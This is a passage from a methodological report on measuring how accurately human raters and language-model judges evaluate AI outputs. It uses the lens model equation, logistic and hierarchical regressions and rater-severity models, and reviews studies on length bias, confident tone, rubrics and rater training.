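The parts can be wrong even when the match is exact, because a regression with many cues and few judgments will overfit, meaning that some of the rater's lapses end up in the estimated weights. Suppose a researcher fits ten uncorrelated cues to 50 judgments from a rater with perfect knowledge and a consistency of 0.67. On average, estimated consistency will be about 0.75, and estimated knowledge will be about 0.90 even if the researcher knows the true cue validities. The product of the two is still 0.67, so it doesn't reveal the error. The rater looks more consistent and less knowledgeable than they are, and the researcher may recommend training when averaging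 would help more.

To detect this, the researcher can fit the rater's weights on some outputs and use them to predict the rater's judgments of others, as Hammond did with his clinicians. The resulting estimate is too low because the weights still contain noise. In the example, the predictions would correlate with the new judgments at only about 0.58. The true figure of 0.67 lies between this estimate and the earlier one.

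The held-out outputs should also be unrelated to the ones used for fitting. In *Represented but misread*, a study of language models as judges of texts, Laubrock (2026) kept each human text and the AI versions derived from it together when splitting the data. Otherwise a classifier could have scored well by recognising the topic. With chatbot ratings, all the answers to one prompt should go on the same side of the split.

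The nurses' results show why this check matters. Their median fitted consistency was 0.999, which would mean that a formula could reproduce the typical nurse's verdicts almost perfectly. Yet when nurses judged the same patients twice, their first and second verdicts correlated at only 0.78 on paper and 0.74 with the mannequin. These figures needn't match the median, because they cover the whole group and the median describes one typical nurse. But with only 20 different patients and several correlated cues, the formulas could easily have overfitted. If that inflated the consistency estimates, the nurses' true knowledge may have been higher than the reported 0.72.

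### Yes-or-no verdicts

Raters often give a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", rather than a score. An ordinary regression can then predict impossible values, such as a 120% chance that the rater says "correct". Logistic regression avoids this by turning the weighted sum of the cues into a probability between 0% and 100%.

The change makes the equation longer. In an ordinary regression, the residual is uncorrelated with the prediction, which is why two of the four terms in the original derivation vanished. A logistic regression's residual is still uncorrelated with each cue, but the predicted probability is a curved function of the cues and may correlate with it. Yang and colleagues therefore used a version with all four terms:

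r_a = G·P_e·P_s + C_1·U_e·U_s + C_2·P_e·U_s + C_3·U_e·P_s

P_e replaces task predictability and is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities for the criterion divided by the standard deviation of the criterion itself. P_s replaces consistency and is the same ratio for the rater's judgments. U_e and U_s are the corresponding ratios for the residuals. G keeps its meaning, C_1 corresponds to the original C, and C_2 and C_3 are the correlations between the predictions for either the criterion or the rater and the residuals for the other.

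For the paper cases, P_e was 0.74 and P_s averaged 0.88. With an average G of 0.72, the first term is 0.47, compared with an average accuracy of 0.55. The extra terms were small but not negligible.

Hamm and Yang compared several versions on the same nurses and summarised the results in the Brunswik Society's newsletter. The logistic version had only a small advantage over ordinary regression. They also tried combining each verdict with the nurse's stated confidence, which turns a yes or no into a graded score. This also had some advantages. They recommend the logistic version in principle, provided raters judge enough cases and the cues aren't too highly correlated. For AI outputs, asking "How sure are you?" after each verdict takes little effort and gets more information from the same number of verdicts.

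Using verdicts also makes the accuracy figure depend on leniency again. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and a rater flags only a tenth of all answers, all correctly. The correlation between verdicts and truth is just 0.33, because the rater misses most of the errors. This rater may tell good answers from bad ones very well but require overwhelming evidence before flagging one. Laubrock separates this ability from the threshold for flagging with signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge's evidence distinguishes two classes, wherever the judge sets the threshold. This method also requires graded judgments, which confidence ratings can provide.

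### Votes between two answers

With pairwise votes, the cues are the differences between the two answers. If answer A has 300 words and B has 200, the length cue is +100. The regression then predicts the probability that the rater picks A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_0 + b_1·D_1 + … + b_k·D_k)))

Each D is the difference between A and B on one cue, and each b is the weight the rater gives that cue. The constant b_0 captures any preference for whichever answer appears first, so the researcher should randomise the order. A second regression uses the same differences to predict which answer is better according to the gold labels.

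The two-cue rater from the earlier example gives support a weight of 0.3 and polish a weight of 0.6, while the cues' validities are 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose output A has one standard deviation more support than output B and one less polish. The rater's weighted difference is 0.3 − 0.6, or −0.3, so the rater will tend to vote for B. The gold standard's weighted difference is 0.6 − 0.2, or +0.4, which favours A.

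Anything the two answers share, including the difficulty of the question, cancels out. The size of the weights reflects the rater's consistency. If two raters weight the cues in the same proportions but one is twice as erratic, that rater's logistic weights will be about half as large.

If the order is random and each pair has a clear winner, accuracy (r_a) is twice the share of correct votes minus one, so 75% correct votes correspond to an accuracy of 0.50. Pairs in which both answers are right, or both wrong, have no winner on correctness, so the researcher has to leave them out or use a finer gold label, such as the number of errors. Leaving them out changes the sample, often considerably.

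*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes a consistency check for relative judgments that doesn't require raters to judge anything twice. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C but then prefers C to A, no single ranking fits the votes. The check is weak with few votes, because a rater who tossed a coin each time would produce such a cycle in only one of every four triples. It also can't detect poor knowledge, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle.

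### When a cue is missing from the list

Having a rater score the same outputs twice can show whether the rater looks inconsistent only because the cue list is too short. An unlisted cue will affect both ratings, whereas random lapses won't recur.

The table compares two raters with the same fitted consistency, 0.671. One is the earlier rater, who checked the sums without the researcher knowing, and the other doesn't check them. The figures are shares of the variance in each rater's scores.

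| | Checks the sums | Doesn't check the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the listed cues (R_s²) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Steady but unexplained | 0.16 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Expected retest correlation | 0.61 | 0.45 |

If the lapses on the two occasions are independent, the retest correlation equals the steady share of the variance. Comparing it with R_s² shows how much of that share the cue list misses. The square root of the retest correlation is the highest consistency any cue list could reach. Here that limit is 0.78, the same as the first rater's consistency once the sums were on the list.

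This takes many repeats. With 50 repeated outputs and a retest correlation of 0.61, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.76, which is too wide to tell these two raters apart. Five repeats per person, as in the nurses' study, are informative only about the group as a whole.

The gap also doesn't show whether the unlisted cue is relevant to the criterion. Residual agreement, C, helps with that, because it stays near zero if the cue is irrelevant. *You don't know what this means to me*, a study of how people judge their own memory, proposes using C to detect personal influences that no general list would contain, such as an item's significance to one participant. C might also detect the specialist knowledge of someone rating AI outputs.

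To find the missing cue, the researcher can read the outputs where the rater's scores differ most from the regression's predictions, and ask the rater to explain some of those scores. Skipping this step can be unfair to the rater. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay many of them, when the instructions or the data may have caused the disagreement.

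### When cues go together

Longer answers often contain more sources, and better answers may be longer. If two cues nearly always rise and fall together, the ratings contain little evidence about which one the rater is using. If the correlation between two cues is 0.8, the standard error of each weight is 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

In the nurses' study, the other four cues predicted 82% of the variation in patients' level of consciousness. This made the weights so uncertain that Yang and colleagues dropped level of consciousness from the analysis they reported. Little predictive information was lost, because the remaining cues contained most of it. But a nurse who responded to consciousness would now seem to be responding to the cues correlated with it. Breathing rate received the largest average weight in the models of both the nurses' verdicts and the patients'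 outcomes, and some of that weight may be due to the missing cue.

*Error Parsing* notes that correlations between the cues can influence G, the measure of knowledge, more than the judge's own weights do. The two-cue rater has a G of 0.707 when support and polish are unrelated. If the two correlate at 0.8 and every weight stays the same, G rises to 0.96. The rater still gives polish twice as much weight as support, but polished answers now tend to be well supported, so the mistake rarely matters.

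A high G from such a sample is correct for that sample but could be badly misleading elsewhere. If a new model writes polished but unsupported answers, the same rater's G will drop even though the rater judges in the same way as before.

A researcher can separate the weights by editing the outputs, for example by making a longer and a shorter version of an answer with the same facts, and seeing how the rating changes. Editing breaks the natural links between cues, so edited outputs are a poor basis for estimating accuracy or task predictability. It therefore makes sense to estimate the terms of the equation from a natural sample and use edited pairs to find out which cue changes the rating.

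### Fitting all the raters together

The usual method fits a separate regression for each rater, estimating that person's weights from their judgments alone. In a 2024 conference talk, *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder argued that this overfits and makes knowledge look lower than it is. Their 2025 preprint, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, sets out the full alternative.

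A hierarchical model fits all the raters at once. It estimates the average weight for each cue, how much raters differ from that average, and each rater's own weights. If a rater has judged only a few outputs, the model moves that rater's weights towards the group average, a correction called shrinkage. Suppose one person's 20 ratings suggest a dislike of cited sources, while nearly everyone else likes them. The model will move that person's weight for cited sources towards the group average, because part of the apparent dislike may be due to chance. If the person shows the same dislike over 500 ratings, the model will move the weight only slightly.

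The preprint tested both methods on simulated judges whose true G was known. The hierarchical estimates were much more accurate, especially when the regressions omitted a cue or an interaction between cues, or got the shape of a relationship wrong. In the talk, Leipold and colleagues also reanalysed five datasets in which people predicted which items they would later remember. The two methods gave different values of G for these datasets, mainly because of shrinkage, and the authors concluded that people judge their own memory better than earlier studies had suggested.

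If the same bias affects other lens model studies, some of the knowledge values in the meta-analyses, such as the 0.38 for psychology, are low partly because each person made too few judgments. That would weaken the case for blaming poor weights. It wouldn't change the accuracy figures, which don't depend on the regressions.

The method should suit AI ratings, where many people each judge a modest number of outputs. Cue validities are easier to estimate here than in the memory studies, where each participant's own recall was the criterion. A gold label for an AI answer is the same for every rater, so the researcher can estimate the validities once, from all the labelled outputs. However, shrinkage will make a lone expert who rightly ignores a cue that everyone else trusts look too much like the other raters, unless the expert has rated many outputs.

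### Having a cue and using it

Even if perfectly estimated, a weight of zero on cited sources could mean that the rater never noticed them or noticed them and wasn't swayed. Two studies from late 2026 separated these possibilities for language models acting as judges.

Laubrock asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and compared their answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The paper describes the process as two lenses in a row, in which the model first encodes the cues in the text and then derives an answer from what it has encoded. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and the models often rated the AI texts as more human. The assistant training that follows a model's initial training made the answers worse on average.

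The training had the opposite effect when the models judged the truth of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly until the training corrected this. Laubrock also applied the lens model equation to some of the models' judgments, using properties of the text as cues.

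We can't probe human raters this way, so, as Laubrock notes, we have to infer their use of cues from their judgments. But one of the paper's controls works for any judge. Simple classifiers based on word counts also separated the texts well, which shows that the texts contained usable evidence. If a simple classifier beats the raters on held-out outputs, low task predictability can't be the whole explanation for their errors.

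*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses a method that needs no access to the judge's internals. In its scenarios, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which claim they would support. Then they swapped the records and measured how often the models changed which claim they supported.

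Several models identified the better source almost every time but differed widely in how much this affected their choices. Qwen3.8-27B was right about the records in 99.5% of cases, yet the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol was right every time, and the swap completely reversed its choices. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 98.8% of cases, and the swap shifted its choices by 33 percentage points. These choices had no gold label, so the results measure cue weights, not accuracy.

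The same experiment would work with people. A researcher could show raters two conflicting answers with different sources, swap the sources for half the raters, and test whether they noticed which source was better. The size of the effect in models is not evidence of its size in people, but for both it matters whether they miss a cue or notice it and give it no weight. A rater who misses the cue needs a clearer display, while one who gives it no weight needs to learn that it matters.

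The design needs one change for human raters. Zhang and colleagues could put each question to a model with no memory of the others, but a person who has just compared two sources will still be thinking about them. In a follow-up with Qwen3.5-27B, just restating the relevant facts before the choice raised the effect of the swap from 1 percentage point to about 26, and adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to 64. To separate noticing from weighing, a study could ask raters to note whether a source supports an answer before they score it, but this could similarly change the weights being measured. It would be safer to ask after the score, or to put the two questions to different people.

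## Knowledge: giving the wrong weight to what is visible

A rater can see everything in an answer and still misjudge it by giving some features too much weight and others too little. In the lens model, this lowers knowledge, G. Whether a weight is wrong depends on the cue's validity, so preferring longer answers can be a mistake with one set of answers and reasonable with another.

Moderate mistakes in weighting reduce accuracy surprisingly little. The table uses the earlier example, in which support from a checked source has a validity of 0.6, polish has a validity of 0.2, and the two are unrelated. The last column shows the accuracy of a perfectly consistent rater.

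| How the rater weights the two cues | Knowledge (G) | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|
| Support three times as much as polish (correct) | 1 | 0.632 |
| Support only | 0.949 | 0.600 |
| Both equally | 0.894 | 0.566 |
| Correct sizes, but polish counts against an answer | 0.800 | 0.506 |
| Polish twice as much as support | 0.707 | 0.447 |
| Polish only | 0.316 | 0.200 |

A rater who gives both cues equal weight loses about a tenth of the possible accuracy, while one who looks only at polish loses more than two thirds. Neglecting the strongest evidence is therefore the worse mistake. With AI answers, that evidence is often the hardest to collect, such as whether a cited source supports the claim.

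### Missing a cue or discounting it

A regression doesn't show whether a rater missed a cue or noticed it and gave it little weight. Suppose one rater takes off two points for every false claim they notice, but notices only 30% of them. Another notices every false claim and takes off 0.6 points for each. Both deduct an average of 0.6 points per false claim, so a regression assigns them the same weight.

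Having both raters score the same answers again will distinguish them only if the first rater's lapses are random. If the first rater always misses errors in the last paragraph, their scores will be as consistent as the second rater's. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find out what each of them read.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded this for 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They blurred the text on the screen, so that crowdworkers had to move the mouse over it to read it, and asked three people to judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. The crowdworkers rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words on average in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They went back to the chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one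 in 25%.

An error near the end of an answer is therefore less likely to affect the vote. It is less clear whether this does any harm. Some raters probably stopped reading because they had already seen that the answer was bad, which is sensible. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), so there is no sign that skimming made the votes less consistent. But de Langis and colleagues had no gold labels to check the votes against, and two raters who both stop early can prefer the same answer despite an error in its last line. The blurred display may also have changed how people read, since some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

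The researchers suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers. This should help raters who miss errors but would do little for those who notice an error and dismiss it.

### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's experiment on tone did have gold labels. The researchers gave five language models from 2023 a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and compared the results with answers written without one. They told the crowdworkers who marked factual errors to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The table leaves out refusals.

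| Tone of the answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers were the least accurate according to the crowdworkers' marks but the most accurate according to the researchers' checks. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers were more accurate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. If the figures are right, the crowdworkers took a confident tone as a sign of accuracy when, in these answers, it went with more errors.

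The researchers' column rests on few cases, however. Their 300 gold labels for factual errors cover five types of instruction, so each row has at most about 60. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers and could be chance. The researchers also knew what the experiment was about when they made the labels, which they concede are not strictly unbiased. The evidence that crowdworkers undercounted errors is stronger. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but there is no obvious reason readers would have become less impressed by confidence.

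The experiment doesn't show whether the crowdworkers missed the errors or discounted them, and the researchers did not record who looked things up. Someone who finds a confident answer convincing may not bother to look anything up. The tone would then affect the judgment indirectly, by making the rater less likely to collect better evidence. In that case, requiring a search for every answer could help as much as a warning about tone.

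Other instructions in the experiment asked the models for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Complex language may therefore have been a weak sign of accuracy to which the crowdworkers gave too little weight. This is only a possibility, because the researchers' two figures differ by about four answers.

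In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much different errors matter to people. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. The researchers used a regression to predict the scores from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less.

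The regression doesn't show that people care little about facts, because it could only use errors that crowdworkers had marked, and the experiment on tone suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. An error that nobody notices can't lower a score. The criterion also matters, because the instructions asked the first group how happy they would be with the answer, and a person may reasonably be unhappier with a refusal than with a slightly wrong date.

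Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. The researchers point out that this could mean either that people reward an assertive tone or that better answers sound more assertive.

### Length and references

Raters can also give too much weight to length and references. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three academic colleagues to evaluate four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. Two analysts evaluated the same answers themselves, then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. They concluded that the evaluators treated long, dense answers and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were outdated, broken or irrelevant.

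Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, while LeChat used 386. The analysts thought Gemini's extra text and references created an illusion of validity that the evaluators did not always criticise. In another case, Gemini correctly told the user that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then added a speculative list of changes by UNESCO. None of the three evaluators objected.

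These are good descriptions of how a rater can go wrong, and the evaluators were researchers who knew the study's purpose. But three evaluators are too few to generalise from, and Oliveira and colleagues did not estimate any cue weights. They also picked out cases where length and references misled the evaluators, without counting the cases where these cues pointed to the better answer. If longer answers were usually more accurate, preferring them would usually be right.

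In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, they asked for work at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities that included precision, completeness and nuance. They used the intended level as the gold label. In 1,530 comparisons between answers from different levels, practising lawyers chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

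The higher-level answers were also longer in 99.3% of these pairs, so the researchers ran a second experiment to test how much length had contributed. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the altered pairs, whose originals they had already judged. They chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of the altered pairs, compared with 70.3% of the originals.

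To work out how much of the original preference was due to length, suppose that being longer adds L percentage points to an answer's chance of winning and being shorter subtracts the same amount. Everything else that favours the excellent answer adds Q points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is then 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

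In the original pairs, always choosing the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time, while the lawyers were right 66.9% of the time. Judged against the intended levels, they gave length too little weight. Their preference for longer answers misled them only in the altered pairs, where the researchers had reversed the relation between length and quality. The lawyers' results therefore don't show that two thirds of their apparent skill was a bias towards long answers.

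Even there, some of the lawyers who switched may have been right, because the longer, rewritten answers had room for more useful analysis and may have been better than the originals. The intended levels are also an imperfect measure of which answer is better. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the higher one in only 69 of 100 pairs in one test and 67 of 100 in the other. The researchers chose fairly small differences in quality to keep the lawyers' task from being trivial.

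The altered pairs resemble the answers from a newly released model that pads its output, so that length is no longer a sign of quality. Before calling a preference for length a bias, a researcher therefore needs to estimate how well length predicts quality in the same set of answers.

The lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64% of the time when the two answers were closest in length and 66% when the gap was widest, with no clear trend in between. They may have responded to which answer was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. If so, a regression that adds a fixed amount for each extra word would fit their choices badly, and a yes-or-no cue for the longer answer would fit better.

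### Teaching raters the true weights

If raters have the wrong weights, the obvious remedy is to teach them better ones. Psychologists have tried three kinds of feedback:

- **Outcome feedback** tells people the correct answer after each judgment.
- **Cognitive feedback** tells them how they have been weighting the cues.
- **Task information** tells them how strongly each cue is actually related to the criterion.

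Karelaia and Hogarth compared the three in their 2007 working paper. People in the learning studies made 103 practice judgments on average. The table shows how much G·R_s, which combines knowledge and consistency, improved from the first block of judgments to the last.

| Feedback | G·R_s at the start | Average gain | Task environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.17 | 92 |
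| Cognitive feedback | 0.48 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 19 |

The raw gains are misleading because people who start lower have more room to improve, and those who received task information started lowest. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore controlled for starting level and for task features such as the number of cues. With these controls, task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G·R_s, depending on the type of regression. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback helped.

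A rater can learn very little about weights from a single outcome. If they vote for a confident answer with two sources and then learn that it was wrong, the tone or the sources may have misled them, or they may just have been unlucky. They would have to remember and compare dozens of such cases to work out how much weight a confident tone deserves. Task information gives them the result of that comparison. A rater might learn from cognitive feedback that they weight polish twice as heavily as support, but they would still have to guess the right ratio. According to earlier research that Karelaia and Hogarth cite, outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with about two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it can even interfere with learning.

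Task information is the only one of the three with any support in this analysis, but the evidence is limited. The gain is in G·R_s, so some or all of it may come from consistency rather than knowledge. The regressions showed no significant effect on accuracy. Few of the environments provided task information, and most of the studies were laboratory tasks with a short list of cues.

Task information for people who rate AI answers could be a short briefing based on answers with gold labels. Using the results on tone, a trainer might tell raters that about a quarter of the assertive answers contained a factual error, compared with an eighth of the cautious ones. The numbers would need regular updates, because raters briefed on one model's answers could learn the wrong weights for the next. In Hosking and colleagues' data, the relation between assertiveness and rated quality differed from model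 to model.

A briefing can also make raters overcorrect. If the lawyers had heard that people are biased towards long answers and had started to ignore length, they would have lost their best guide to the intended quality of the original pairs. General warnings about bias carry this risk because they include no estimate of how well a cue predicts quality, so a briefing with actual error rates is safer.

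Practice seems to help more when the cues are related to one another, as they usually are in AI answers. Where cues were highly correlated, G·R_s averaged 0.83 in environments where people had a chance to learn and 0.46 in those where they didn't. Where cues were unrelated, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it compares different studies and includes only about a dozen environments of each kind with highly correlated cues. Wrong weights also reduce accuracy less when cues are correlated, so some people may have scored well without learning the right ones.

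Hiring more experienced people may not improve the weights either. Experts in the working paper had a lower average G than novices, 0.68 against 0.83, though they also faced less predictable tasks. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for task predictability and residual agreement, experts and novices matched the true weights equally well, and the experts' only advantage was consistency. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers with 20 or more years of experience chose the higher-level answer 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges, or they may have used different and perhaps better standards of quality than those in the prompt that produced the levels. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations, because the intended level was the only gold label.

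### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth, so the rater doesn't choose the weights. The rater only decides whether each item is present, and the points add up to a score. Knowledge then depends largely on whoever wrote the rubric. In the example with two cues, a rubric that covers only polish has a G of 0.316, even if the raters apply it perfectly.

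*JudgmentBench* tested rubrics against direct comparisons. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods, comparing pairs of answers on one task and scoring single answers with a rubric on the next. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
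| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Scoring with the rubrics took more than twice as long per judgment and did little better than chance. The gap is much wider in the second row because pooling cancels random lapses. If individual lawyers are right 67% of the time, a large group will usually get the order right. Pooling rubric scores also cancels random lapses, but it can't correct errors in the rubric's weights.

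To find out why the rubrics did so badly, the researchers compared the points that answers of different levels had received on the same item. About three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most items recorded something that both answers had or both lacked. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one in 14% of comparisons and fewer in 11%. A ceiling on the scores was not the reason, since the answers had not all received top marks, and removing the penalties for things like invented facts made little difference to the lawyers' results.

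The rubrics may also have measured a different kind of quality. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities used to create the levels, but most of those items were about completeness. An answer that handled ambiguity well or reached a clear conclusion would have earned little extra credit. These weights are wrong only if the intended level is the right criterion. A law firm that mainly wants to know whether an associate has covered every point might prefer them.

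Length also complicates the comparison. According to the calculation with L and Q, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. This doesn't show that the methods are equal, because the two figures come from different sets of judgments and the researchers did not test the rubrics on the altered pairs. But much of the advantage of direct comparison may have come from letting the lawyers use length, which happened to be a very good cue. AI judges showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the higher-level answer 89% of the time in direct comparisons and 47% with rubrics, and length could have helped it too.

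Another weakness of rubrics is that raters don't always judge the items separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly rated these as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on what the user asked. A bad overall impression had apparently influenced their ratings of individual items, which psychologists call a halo effect. Evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study had separate questions for correctness, depth, relevance and other qualities, but they similarly confused them with one another and sometimes gave high scores alongside critical comments.

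When this happens, the rubric no longer replaces the rater's own weights. If an impressive tone makes every item look better, it raises the total score even though tone isn't on the rubric. Having a separate rater score only the factual items might prevent this, at some extra cost.

Rubrics can be useful even when their total score is a poor guide to quality, because they record what the rater noticed on each item, which a vote between two answers does not. A researcher with gold labels could keep these records, discard the points the rubric's author assigned, and estimate from the labels how much each item should count. That would correct the weights without having the lawyers judge anything again. It can't help with items that nearly every answer satisfies, or with qualities that no item mentions.

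A checklist can also remind raters what to look for before they give an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors than the scores of crowdworkers who saw no list. The researchers interpret this as priming. But the first group had marked the errors themselves, and a person who dislikes an answer may both mark more errors and give a lower score. The closer relation therefore doesn't prove that the checklist improved how raters weighed the errors.

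### Guidelines and training

Companies that collect ratings usually rely on written guidelines, training and selective hiring. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA collected preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of answers from over 6,400 people. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Raters could search the internet to check claims but could not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. For NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, raters had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining.

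Some of the guidelines directly set how much a visible feature should count. Raters of code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and raters of answers in other languages had to penalise a reply in the wrong language. The language rule is hard to dispute. The code rule is right if the criterion includes readability, but it could do harm if the criterion is only whether the code works, because well-commented code can still fail.

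Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. The figure is hard to interpret because the filtering was bound to leave high agreement. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three judgments that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those three were too far apart.

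Agreement would be a poor test of guidelines even without the filter. If all raters follow an instruction to reward comments in code, their judgments will become more alike even if comments have nothing to do with the criterion. Training can also change how people use the scale. Raters from one supplier mostly called an answer "better", while those from another more often called it only "slightly better" or gave opposing verdicts that cancelled out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first supplier may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though the second group also had different and possibly easier prompts.

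The dataset has no comparison group without guidelines or training, so it can't show whether either made the raters more accurate. An experiment could test this by giving one group of raters the usual guidelines, a second group the same guidelines plus the measured validity of each cue, and a third group neither. All three would judge new answers that have gold labels. Comparing each group's cue weights with the true validities would show whether the instructions improved the raters' knowledge or only taught them to agree with each other.

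## Consistency: judging the same output differently

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and inconsistency is only one possible reason they disagree. If two people give the same answer a 4 and a 7, one of them may have been tired. They may also care about different things, with one reading for facts and the other for tone. Or they may think equally well of the answer, but one marks more generously.

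In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*, describes the same mixture in managers' ratings of their staff. "Occasion noise" comes from a manager's good and bad days, and "level noise" from the difference between generous and strict managers. Managers also respond to particular people in idiosyncratic ways. Sibony says that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance.

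In the lens model equation, only variation within one rater counts as inconsistency. If a rater has unusual weights but applies them consistently, any loss of accuracy appears in the knowledge term. Leniency doesn't appear in the equation, because raising all of a rater's scores by the same amount doesn't change the correlations.

Agreement figures can't show whether raters disagree because they are inconsistent or because they weight the cues differently. Two raters like the one in the two-cue example, who weights polish twice as heavily as support and has a consistency of 0.671, would have scores that correlate at 0.45 if their lapses were independent. Two perfectly consistent raters' scores would also correlate at 0.45 if one rater used those same weights and the other looked only at support. The difference appears only when everyone scores the same answers again. The inconsistent raters'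 new scores would correlate at 0.45 with their old ones, while the consistent raters' scores would be identical to their old ones.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) illustrate the value of repetition with two imaginary annotators who each label the same claims twice as true, false or unverifiable. One annotator is inconsistent about "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth", answering "true" the first time and "false" the second. For a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one annotator is right both times and the other wrong both times, because only one has medical expertise. A single round of labels would not have distinguished the vitamin D disagreement from any other.

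However, a retest won't reveal ambiguous instructions. Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can each repeat their own ratings perfectly, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

### Estimating leniency

Raters usually score different sets of outputs, so a rater with a low average may be strict or may have scored a poor batch. Researchers in educational testing have the same problem with exam markers and use item response models to estimate the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together.

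Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which included differently trained models, human writers and a baseline that just copied an article's first three sentences. The model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring scores, k−1 and k:

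log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of the higher score and P_(k−1) that of the lower one. θ is the summary's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is that rater's own threshold for moving up to score k. Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. Between those two scores, a rater one unit more severe chooses the 6 only 27% of the time, and a rater one unit less severe chooses it 73% of the time.

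The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps. If two raters have scored some of the same summaries and one is usually a point lower, the model can attribute the gap to severity and correct all of the stricter rater's scores. Without overlap, either direct or through other raters, the model can't distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings per output, such as three to five. Many of the OpenAI summaries had only one rater. But most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and some summaries had two raters, and together these provided enough links.

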